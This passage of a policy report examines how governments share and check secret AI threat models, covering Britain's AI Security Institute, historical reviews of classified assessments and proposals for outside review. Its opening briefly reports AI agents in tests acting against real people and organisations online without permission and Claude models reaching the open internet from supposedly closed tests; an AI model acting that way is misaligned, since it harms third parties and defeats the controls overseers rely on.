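The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also paused its most dangerous cyber tests. In August it had disclosed that AI agents in one of its exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. AISI tightened its controls with the NCSC's support and was ready to resume most of its testing only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).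 Even with full access, it therefore could not have run its hardest tests on Mythos 5.1 in early September.

There is no sign that any American official cited that incident as a reason to delay sharing, though one might reasonably have done so. Anthropic had problems of its own, and published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. The exclusion doesn't seem to have been aimed at Britain, since ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. The agency started testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

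Observers disagreed about how Britain should respond. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" to base a British AI strategy on AISI for more than the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require a test before a company sold a model in Britain, but it would not help much with a model that the company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

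Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw this as a loss for safety in general, because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. His point is fair as far as testing goes, and it applies to the United States as much as to Britain. American agencies know more about some attackers, but a second team with different tests can find weaknesses that the first missed.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

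Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and no one has publicly confirmed that AISI has tested it. In its December study of Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI used Mythos 5 for comparison and acknowledged that Anthropic had more capable models. AISI may have chosen Mythos 5 to measure how far downloadable models lag behind, so the choice is only weak evidence that it lacked access to a newer model. AISI needed nobody's permission to test Kimi, a Chinese model it could download, but it depends on American goodwill to test the best models made by an ally.

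### What allied institutes can tell each other

Even if AISI gets a model on time, it may not learn what American agencies fear about it. Those agencies can mark intelligence as not releasable to foreigners, and nuclear information is harder still to share. The Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before the United States can give Restricted Data to another country, and Britain has had one since 1958. A threat model usually combines several pieces of information, and officials can share all of it only as widely as they can share the most sensitive piece. An ally is therefore likely to receive the conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

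A conclusion can mislead another country if it is shared without the reason behind it. In the invented cyberattack at the start of this report, an agency raised its estimate of the attackers' chance of getting past a network's monitoring from 0.05 to 0.4 because they had a contact inside the monitoring company. Suppose American officials give a British institute the 0.4 but withhold the reason to protect their informant. If British networks use another monitoring company, the right figure for Britain may still be 0.05. The institute would then overestimate the risk that AI adds by a factor of eight, and nobody in London would know enough to correct the error.

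Hidden sources can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose British analysts put the chance that a group is planning an attack at 20%, or odds of one to four. An informant's report that is four times as likely if the plan is real as if it isn't would raise the odds to one to one, or 50%. If a second American agency then sends them the same informant's claim without identifying the source, the analysts may count it again and raise the odds to four to one, or 80%, even though they have learned nothing new.

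Companies add their own restrictions. A developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model has commercial reasons to limit who sees the results, even when they contain no government secrets. AISI might find a serious weakness that it can discuss with the developer but not with a third country, at least until the model is released.

British and American testers have worked around some of these problems by focusing on what models can do. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. They worked together again on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each side could run its own tests and compare scores without revealing an informant. The published reports contain much less about which attackers the two governments have in mind, so they are better evidence of shared testing than of a shared threat model.

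AISI also made agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. Such agreements can help institutes compare methods and avoid repeating each other's work, but they cannot give AISI permission to share American secrets or an American company's unreleased model. Sharing intelligence should be easier with Australia, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States. Germany is not a member, so it would probably receive a British threat model containing American intelligence only after heavy editing, if at all.

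The American framework for covered frontier models could restrict sharing further. It might require companies that join to withhold their models from foreign governments during the American review, or it might let each company decide. Outsiders can't tell which, because the text is still secret. The September request is evidence that the administration was willing to restrict access, but the request may have been separate from the framework, and its reversal in October may not have changed the framework's text.

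## Earlier secret threat assessments and what outside reviewers found

No outside panel is publicly known to have read a classified AI threat model, so it is hard to say how often governments get such models wrong. But outsiders have examined some older secret assessments of other threats. Three well-documented cases are an American assessment of bioterrorism from 2006, Britain's national risk assessment, and the American and British judgements of 2002 about Iraq's weapons. Reviewers found serious mistakes in all three. Secrecy caused some and hid others, but people make many of the same kinds of mistakes in published work.

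### The bioterrorism event tree

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired Battelle, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, classifying it as Secret. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with each, and DHS wanted officials to use the ranking when deciding which defences to fund. DHS also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. A committee of 13 experts from fields including statistics, decision analysis and public health wrote the review, which the National Research Council (2008) published in September of that year.

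The assessment used an event tree, a series of branching steps with a probability assigned to each branch. Engineers had developed such trees to study accidents at nuclear reactors, where a part either works or fails and the result leads to the next branch. The bioterrorism tree had 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. Most of the others were choices the attackers made, such as which target to attack and which agent to use.

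Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path through the tree, as in the invented cyberattack at the start of this report, and multiplied the result by the expected number of deaths. They then added up the results for all of an agent's paths to get that agent's risk. A typical path might have a probability of about one in ten billion and end in tens of thousands of deaths. One agent's tree had 1,184 paths, and the largest tree had 192,928. With so many tiny numbers, nobody could tell by looking at a tree whether its results were sensible.

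### Who supplied the attackers' probabilities

Intelligence about real terrorists should have been most useful for predicting their choices. For each branch of the tree, experts agreed on a probability and a range showing how unsure they were. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges and solved the tree for each set.

The committee and the department gave different accounts of who the experts were. The committee wrote that, according to the documentation, most came from Battelle. In its rebuttal, DHS (2008) wrote that intelligence analysts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices after discussing the terrorists' aims. Both accounts could be partly right if Battelle's staff handled the technical steps and the analysts estimated the terrorists' choices. But a reader without a clearance can't tell how many of the numbers were based on evidence about real groups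 rather than educated guesses.

The experts probably did a good deal of guessing about terrorists' preferences, which the assessment listed as one of three areas where critical knowledge was missing. Their guesses had a large effect on the ranking, because they put about an 80% chance on terrorists choosing one of just three agents. The committee complained that nobody could work this out from the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

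The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, criticised the department's approach. It argued that the key questions were about actual adversaries' intentions and abilities, and quoted a warning that a focus on technology alone can lead people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

### An attacker who changes plans

The committee's most important objection was that the tree treated a terrorist's decisions as random events. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008) describes a tree that picks a branch at random at every step, with probabilities that stay the same whatever the defenders do. If scientists found that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would predict more deaths from that agent, but it would not make terrorists any more likely to choose it.

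An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose terrorists can bring a weapon in through a port or an airport, and a successful attack by either route kills 1,000 people. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the terrorists will choose the port. At present, an attack through the port succeeds 50% of the time and one through the airport 40%. The defenders have the resources either to guard the port heavily, which cuts its success rate to 5%, or to guard both places moderately, which cuts each rate to 20%.

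| Defence | Expected deaths per attack if 80% of attackers always choose the port | Expected deaths per attack if attackers choose the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| No new guards | 480 | 500 |
| Guard the port heavily | 120 | 400 |
| Guard both moderately | 200 | 200 |

An analyst who assumes the probabilities of attack are fixed would recommend guarding the port and forecast a 75% fall in deaths. But attackers who notice the guards will go to the airport instead and kill twice as many people as if the defenders had guarded both places.

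The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* therefore proposed several ways for the model to work out the attackers' choices instead of taking them from experts. The simplest was to keep much of the tree but have the attacker take whichever branch leads to the highest expected damage. A more ambitious model has three moves: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender limits the harm with whatever is already in place. The committee also suggested exercises in which people play the terrorists. These are a fairly cheap way for officials to find what they have overlooked, but they can't show how to divide a budget.

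Five committee members made the case more plainly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which imagined using the same method before September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The comparison is a little unfair, because an event tree adds up many possible attacks, and the total risk can be large even if the risk from each attack is small. But it does show how odd it is to treat the steps of a carefully chosen plan as unlikely chance events.

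The department replied that its analysts had already accounted for terrorists' intelligence and aims in their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had said at a meeting in February 2007 that this was entirely possible. The department also thought the committee's models made terrorists too clever. Even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict which attack would kill the most people, and terrorists were unlikely to do better. The important figure was the number of deaths they believed an attack would cause, and there was even less intelligence about that.

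This is a good argument against assuming that attackers always find the best plan. In the invented example, terrorists who hadn't noticed the new guards would keep going to the port, and guarding it would work well. But the argument doesn't justify fixed probabilities. Analysts who estimate terrorists' choices today can't account for a defence that nobody has proposed yet, so the department would need new estimates from them for every defence it considered.

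Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem either. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe two possible attacks that would each kill a million people if they succeeded. One has a 60% chance of success and the other 30%. A defender who expects terrorists to choose the likelier attack spends the whole budget defending against it, which cuts its toll to 100,000 if it succeeds. But if the terrorists can find out beforehand whether that attack will work, and switch to the other if it won't, the expected toll is 180,000. Splitting the money so that either attack would kill 200,000 if it succeeded would have reduced the expected toll to 144,000. Classifying the defender's analysis wouldn't stop the terrorists from switching, because in this example they rely on their own research.

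Secrecy did not cause this flaw. The method came from published studies of reactor safety. Other specialists defended its use for terrorism in a scientific journal, and Brown and Cox answered them there. The department also had two risk experts poll their peers, and concluded from the replies that the method was at best reasonable and at worst debatable. Secrecy mainly limited how many people could join the argument while the department was still designing the assessment.

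### Results without units

The assessment reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all 28, without giving the total or any expected deaths. If there had been only three agents, with 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths, they would have appeared as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The committee pointed out that even an improvement as large as cutting every agent's toll to a third would not change any published result, which made the chart nearly useless for deciding whether a defence was worth buying.

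The shares were also classified and the committee had access to them, so classification does not explain the missing total. The committee guessed that someone had wanted to soften some stark numbers. The department answered that it had explained the method, that its customers in the White House had asked only for relative risk, and that it could easily remove the scaling. It had explained how it did the division, but the reviewers still couldn't convert the shares back into deaths, so they couldn't check the results independently.

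The committee also found a mathematical mistake. After a successful attack, terrorists might keep attacking until someone stopped them. If each further attack has a chance *p* of getting through, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 0.9. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25. The committee knew something was wrong because the formula still gave 1.25 when *p* was 1, and in that case the attacks should never stop. Battelle then sent a corrected formula, which gave 91.

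The department called the original mistake a typographical error. It argued that the error made no difference because the results were only shares of the total, so a factor that multiplies every agent's risk cancels out. That is true if the factor is the same for every agent, but in the committee's description of the tree, the chance of repeat attacks and the choice of target both depended on the first stage. The factor may therefore have varied somewhat between agents, and an outsider would need the classified numbers to check.

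Mistakes like this are common in open research too, but any statistician who read a published version could have found this one by trying a single value of *p*. Because the document was secret, the mistake remained until the department invited reviewers in.

### How access changed the verdict

The committee first met in August 2006 and heard two days of briefings. In its interim report, it found the method "adequate but incomplete", a phrase DHS later quoted back to the committee. In its final report, it concluded that officials should not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the flaws. The committee explained that it had received the full document only after finishing the interim report, and had found errors that the briefings did not reveal.

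The department disputed this. Its security records showed that it had sent copies to the chairman and another key member in October 2006, before the interim report. It also complained that the committee had known about several of the supposedly decisive problems since its first meeting. Even if only two members had the document early, they could have warned the others. But the change of mind is still a reason to be cautious about briefings, which are prepared by people who believe in their work. A reviewer who has only heard a presentation can judge whether a method sounds reasonable, but not whether it was carried out correctly.

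The reviewers may have made a mistake of their own when they criticised the department's model of how infections spread as too complex for the available data. The department replied that the reviewers had looked at a model it was planning for 2008. In 2006 it had used that kind of model for only the six contagious agents. The department also traced part of the criticism to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had attended part of one meeting. In the published report, the committee thanked Lipsitch for letting it paraphrase his remarks, but it kept the recommendation.

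The National Academies had outside experts check the committee's report before publication. Those experts could not read the classified assessment, as the department pointed out, so they could not have noticed if the committee had described the wrong model. The department had an obvious interest in discrediting the review, but it was right on this point.

Secrecy also delayed the committee's report. The committee finished its deliberations in May 2007, and the department received the draft for a security review in January 2008. The review was meant to catch classified details, but staff also used it to prepare a long rebuttal of the findings. The committee reworded a few passages that readers might misinterpret but kept its main conclusion. The assessment was more than two and a half years old by the time the public could read the committee's report.

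### What the department changed

The department corrected the formula and, in its 2008 edition, added economic, agricultural and environmental damage. It adopted a new way of expressing relative risk that Pollock had helped to develop, but this still hid the absolute numbers. It also planned to start exploring models of attackers' decisions in the 2009 financial year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* (2008), DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left it to decide which ones qualified. Parnell and colleagues judged that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would have altered the committee's view of the method.

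By 2011, other agencies had gained more say in the department's terrorism risk assessments. According to the congressional watchdog GAO, the department was developing them through interagency groups that could examine and comment on the models. It had no written procedures for this, though, and health officials wanted to be more involved in some of the related work. GAO later found that the department was using the bioterrorism assessment to choose research projects, whose results had improved its data on eight agents since 2010. This is a sensible use even for a flawed model, because it can show which unknowns matter most.

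Outsiders gained much less. In 2011 the department gave a wider national study estimates from a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. An unclassified DHS description shows the estimates were marked both Secret and not releasable to foreigners.

### Britain's national risk assessment

Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment covers natural hazards and accidents as well as deliberate attacks. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled a senior official's evidence that other governments regarded it as "a gold standard". The assessment ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but officials had influenza in mind. The advice was that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths, and by the time of the debate there had been about 211,000.

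Arbuthnot had chaired the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee's announcement, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, criticised the government's approach to assessing and managing risks as "centralised and opaque". According to Computer Weekly, the committee wanted ministers to abandon the "culture of secrecy" around the assessment and bring in outside specialists. It also found that the government had no plans to involve its new science and technology strategy bodies in the assessment, which left out some experts who already worked for the government.

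The Cabinet Office also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering, which published its lessons in 2023, to review the method. The academy recommended that officials consider several scenarios for each risk instead of one "reasonable worst case", look harder at how one crisis can set off another, and consult a wider range of experts. A single scenario makes it easy to compare floods with terrorist attacks on one chart, but it encourages departments to prepare for the particular event described, as they did with influenza.

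The Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in its first report, in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its influenza plans mostly assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading, so officials had given too little thought to mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The inquiry also found groupthink among advisers and officials, and too little challenge from outside. It recommended that the government regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders whose job is to challenge the accepted view.

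The government published the estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease in the 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, alongside an estimate of up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza. Any epidemiologist could have objected that a coronavirus might spread as widely as influenza. Some may have, but they had no regular way to change the estimate, and the register gave little of the reasoning behind it. Publishing an estimate is therefore not enough to get it checked. People with the right knowledge also have to be able to see how officials reached it, and officials have to be willing to listen.

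The government has since published more. The 2023 register drew directly on the classified assessment and gave the likelihood and scale of impact of 89 risks. Its pandemic scenario no longer depended on influenza and allowed for up to 840,000 deaths. Officials still left out some sensitive details, mainly about deliberate attacks. That is reasonable, since terrorists could use the register to look for gaps, but it means that outsiders can now check the assessments of natural hazards much better than those of malicious ones. The House of Lords has returned to the subject with a new committee on national resilience, which was due to report by 30 November 2026, according to the Hazards Forum (2026).

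### Iraq and the sources that analysts could not check

The clearest errors caused by secrecy came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and British intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Two official inquiries read the classified record and published their findings. Lord Butler's British inquiry reported in July 2004, and the American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005.

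Much of the American case on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making them. German intelligence passed on his information but would not let the Americans interview him. American analysts received his claims in about 100 reports, and the commission concluded that he had made the claims up. Some CIA officers had heard doubts about him before the war, but many of the people who relied on his story had not. Analysts could assess whether his laboratories were technically plausible, but most knew too little about him to judge whether he was lying.

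Butler described a similar failure in London. In September 2002, while the government was preparing its public dossier on Iraq, the Secret Intelligence Service received a report from a new source that Iraq was speeding up production of chemical and biological agents. The service considered the source so sensitive that it did not show the report to the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on these weapons. Those experts thought parts of the draft dossier were worded too confidently, but their managers, who had been told of the new report, overruled them. The service withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Butler concluded that the experts should have seen the report.

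In both cases, officials had a proper reason to protect a source, but doing so kept the information from people who might have spotted its weakness. The commission also found that the president's daily intelligence briefings repeated claims so often that the claims seemed to have many sources when they had very few.

Other mistakes had little to do with secrecy. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and analysts assumed that it was doing so again. Many took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. Researchers who use only public sources can reason the same way, and many outside experts also believed that Iraq had the weapons. Letting those experts read the intelligence might have exposed the weak sources, but it would not necessarily have changed an assumption they shared with the analysts.

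### When the secret knowledge was better

The bioterrorism review contains no case where secret knowledge proved better than public belief. The committee examined the method, not the quality of the intelligence, and too few biological attacks have occurred to test the predictions.

The Iraq inquiries also looked at intelligence on other countries, and both treated the work on A. Q. Khan's network as a success. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, ran a network that sold equipment for enriching uranium. American and British agencies secretly traced it for years and learned that Libya was a customer while the public knew little about Libya's nuclear programme. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December Libya agreed to give up its programme.

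An outside expert working from published material would have underestimated Libya's progress, perhaps badly. Publishing the intelligence early would also have warned Khan's suppliers and given them time to hide. But the agencies could check their information better than they could with Curveball, because they had several kinds of information about the network and the centrifuge parts on the ship were physical evidence.

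## Proposals for checking a secret threat model without publishing it

Secrecy helped the agencies trace Khan's network, but it also kept Curveball's story from people who might have questioned it. Several proposals address this tradeoff by letting a few more people see a secret threat model or by publishing the parts that don't need to be secret. They differ mainly in which mistakes the new readers could catch.

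### Research centres as assessors of the NSA benchmark

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow, proposed changes to NSA's classified cyber benchmark in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu would move the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofits run mostly for the government. Liu suggests four that already have secure buildings and cleared staff, including Lincoln Laboratory at MIT and a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE.

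NSA and its partner agencies would still write the benchmark, and the public would see no more of it than now. A developer that volunteered a model would give a centre access to it. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers, keep full logs, and then send the government a classified report with one of three verdicts on each standard: "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". NSA's director would make the final decision.

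A centre could catch a marking mistake, or notice that NSA had treated two companies' models differently. It is much less likely to catch a badly chosen threshold, because its job is to measure models against a standard someone else wrote. In the invented cyberattack at the start of this report, a centre could confirm the threefold improvement in program-writing but would have no reason to question the agency's estimate for the monitoring step. Asking the centres to review the benchmark as well as apply it would fix much of this problem.

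Liu's main precedent is FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies decide whether to use them. But FedRAMP's standards are public, so a cloud company that disagrees with an assessor can cite the rule, which an AI developer could not do with a secret benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, or about $1.3 million to $1.7 million each if the lower cost goes with the lower number. The work would need 38 to 58 full-time staff, less than 1% of the total that Congress lets the Defense Department use at such centres. The federation acknowledges in its memo that these are rough guesses. It rejects CAISI for the job partly because CAISI has too little money.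 Even the lower running cost is twice CAISI's whole budget, which the Associated Press reports is $10 million a year. The federation's stronger reason is that the security agencies are unlikely to give classified testing to a body outside the security community.

NSA has not publicly adopted the plan. The centres would also depend on the agencies they check, because the departments that carry out the executive order sponsor them. Liu replies that the centres can't take developers' money and so have no stake in the result, but accepts that they are "not perfectly insulated". A sponsor outside the security agencies might help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind at the Commerce Department.

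### Panels of cleared scientists

A panel of outside scientists could examine whether the threat model itself makes sense, which Liu's assessors would not do. The established American example is JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the government since 1960. Most have security clearances, and they spend part of each summer working on questions from government agencies.

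In 2006 JASON reviewed classified work by the weapons laboratories on how the plutonium in nuclear warheads ages. It agreed that the plutonium in most warhead types should last at least 100 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60 years. Congress was then considering whether to pay for a factory to make replacements. JASON published a short unclassified summary, which gave the public a conclusion from people who had seen the data and didn't work for the laboratories.

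A similar panel could read an AI threat model in full, including the estimates of what attackers can do, and ask where each number came from. It might catch a faulty formula, as the reviewers of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment did once they had the full document. It could also notice that three reports all came from the same informant, if the agency let it see the sources. It would be less likely to correct an assumption that most scientists share. The panel would need little more than a few weeks of each member's time and a secure place to work. But a summer study is too slow for a decision about a model that a company wants to release next month, so panels are better suited to checking the method once a year than to judging each model.

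JASON's unclassified report on AI, which the Defense Department released in 2017, was about what the technology could do for the department. JASON is not publicly known to have reviewed a threat model for AI misuse.

The main objection to panels is that cleared reviewers come from a small circle and rely on the agencies for access and money. JASON's history supports this. It chooses its own members, and in 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding it after it refused to admit people the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding, but the department ended that contract in 2019, and NNSA stepped in to keep the group going. MITRE, which Liu suggests as an assessor, has managed JASON's contracts, so two apparently separate checks could involve the same organisation.

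JASON, however, kept its independence in 2002 and survived. The bioterrorism committee told the department that commissioned it not to base decisions on the assessment. Reviewers with secure jobs elsewhere can give that kind of answer without risking their livelihoods. A government could make such answers easier to give by paying a panel from a budget that the reviewed agency doesn't control, and by giving security clearances to some people who have never worked for that agency. Vetting new members would take months, so officials would have to choose them before a crisis.

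### Clearances for developers' staff

Developers know better than any panel what their models can do. If a few of their employees had clearances and a need to know, an agency could show them the threat model and ask whether it had misjudged the technology. They might point out that an older model already does what worries the agency, or that users can't use the dangerous ability through the company's service.

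The government already has arrangements for AI developers to do classified work. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise the national laboratories on AI safety in their nuclear security work, and CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. But a clearance to work on one project doesn't entitle anyone to read the threat model behind a decision about their own company. No agency has said publicly that it has shown a developer such a threat model.

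Clearances are slow to get, and the company needs approved premises for handling secrets. American clearances are also normally open only to citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. A small developer might have nobody suitable, so the arrangement could give the largest companies another advantage.

Cleared employees also can't tell their colleagues what they have learned. Suppose one of them learns that a terrorist group keeps failing at a particular step in making a weapon. The engineers who build the company's safeguards need to block help with that step, but the employee can't explain why, and even an unexplained instruction could give the secret away. Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem with a "tearline", a version of a report written for people with a lower clearance or none. The nuclear indicator list that NNSA gave Anthropic works similarly. A cleared employee could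 help write such a list and check that engineers can use it.

A more awkward problem is that seeing classified evidence can prevent a developer from criticizing it publicly. Anthropic was able to dispute the Amazon report in public within hours of the June export order. If officials had instead shown the same findings to one cleared employee as classified evidence, the company might have understood the government's case better but been unable to answer it publicly. Developers would therefore need a way to raise disagreements with someone outside the agency who can also see the evidence.

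### Legislators with access to secrets

That person could be a legislator. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, has nine members from both houses of Parliament. They can see secret material that other legislators cannot, although ministers can withhold some of it. The committee sends its reports to the prime minister before publishing them, and the prime minister can have sensitive passages replaced with asterisks.

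The committee could ask GCHQ what it had told AISI about attackers, and whether anyone had disagreed. Examining AISI itself would be harder, because AISI belongs to the science department and didn't exist when Parliament set the committee's powers in 2013. A full inquiry might need the prime minister's agreement to widen the committee's remit. The committee is not publicly known to have examined an AI threat model.

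Publication can also be slow. The committee's report on Russia reached the prime minister in October 2019 but did not come out until July 2020, after a general election and a long wait for new committee members. Nine months is a long time in AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5's hacking ability after about five months.

In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees have similar access. In October 2002, the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons based on a classified estimate. The Senate committee compared the two after the invasion and found that the public paper had left out caveats, which misrepresented what analysts believed. Only someone who had read both versions could have caught this error. The committee's members could have read the classified estimate before the war, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past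 its summary.

Legislators are better able to spot political pressure or an ignored dissent than a mistake in the probabilities. They can call the NSA director to explain a decision, but most would need technical staff to tell them what to ask. Hiring a few cleared specialists would cost much less than Liu's plan. Party loyalty is harder to fix, because members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him.

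### Letting outsiders test the AI model instead

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which sets out how companies could let independent evaluators examine their models without losing control of them. The framework draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. It doesn't cover access for government regulators or deal with government secrets, but outsiders who can test a model properly can at least check the technical part of a government's claim about it.

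The framework uses three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator also gets some information about how the model works and may be able to retrain it on new examples. The highest level gives full access to the weights, the training data and the company's own threat models. The lowest level is enough to test whether a safeguard blocks a known trick, but an evaluator would usually need more access to find out what the model could do without its safeguards.

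Hurel and colleagues then rate the security risks of each type of access and suggest controls, such as passwords that expire automatically and access that depends on an evaluator's clearance. They rate letting an evaluator change the model's weights as the greatest risk. They treat test results and threat models as less sensitive, rating the risk of accidental exposure as high but the risk that they would help someone use a model as a weapon as low. These ratings are expert judgements about companies' documents, so they are of little use for judging a government threat model that might reveal an informant.

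Companies already use outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but each company decides how much the evaluators can see. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard, and they don't estimate what the one they propose would cost. Such a standard may soon be useful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor who can only chat with a model won't be able to check much, and even one with full access could not tell whether the government is right about who wants to misuse the model.

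### Publishing part of the answer

A government can also publish the method of a test while keeping the questions secret. NIST has tested face-recognition software in roughly this way for years, using photographs the companies haven't seen and publishing the results. In July 2026 it launched an AI evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

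If the government publishes its test method, a reader can check whether the test measures a relevant skill and whether the scoring is sensible. An independent laboratory can also write its own questions to the same specification. Suppose a model scores 60% on 400 secret questions but 45% on the laboratory's 400. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so either one set is harder or someone marked one of them wrongly. The reader couldn't tell which from the scores, but would have a reason to ask. The government could let a cleared reviewer compare the two sets, and could publish old questions once they are no longer sensitive.

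De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the same division for NSA's benchmark. The US government has long published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggers an export control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests that it publish a similar trigger for AI, such as the computing power used in training or a category of hacking ability. Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. De Mooy would therefore use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

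De Mooy also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Readers could use these to check whether reviews overran the 30-day limit, but not whether a delay was justified. A developer whose model the government restricted would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another authority. Liu's memo also proposes publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models, at a one-off cost of about $2.5 million. A hospital or power company could then work out whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if a less suitable rival got access.

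Agencies can publish a conclusion along with how sure they are of it. American intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence. A 30% chance stated with low confidence may rest on one weak source, so a new report could easily change it. Readers can't check the sources, but they can record the forecasts and see how often they come true. The few public forecasts about AI, such as NCSC's, are too vague for this, but someone with a clearance could score the secret ones and publish only the overall result. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this for a Canadian intelligence unit in 2014. They scored more than 1,500 forecasts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Barnes had been a manager in the unit, so the check was not fully independent.

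Controlled indicator lists, like the one NNSA gave Anthropic, let the public verify the least. Only a cleared reviewer with the full threat model could check such a list for missing indicators.

Partial publication can also mislead. Suppose a secret report contains six reassuring findings and four worrying ones, and officials remove three of the worrying ones because they would help attackers. Everything left is true, but readers see six reassuring findings and only one worrying one. The CIA's 2002 paper on Iraq did something similar by dropping caveats. The best remedy is to mark every cut and have a cleared reviewer confirm that the public version would lead a reader to the same overall conclusion as the secret one. If it wouldn't, the agency could publish the conclusion alone, which is less informative but harder to misread.

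### The bills before Congress

American agencies have no general duty to publish any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Several bills would put government testing into law, but they focus more on who tests models than on opening the government's own threat models to review.

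| Bill | Who would test or check models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | House Science Committee advanced it in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by the government | July version in committee, with a revised version since |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
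| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | In the Senate since September 2025 |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported on Obernolte's bill, which would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. The bill text released by House Science Committee Republicans (2026) provides for classified and unclassified evaluations, but developers would still choose whether to take part.

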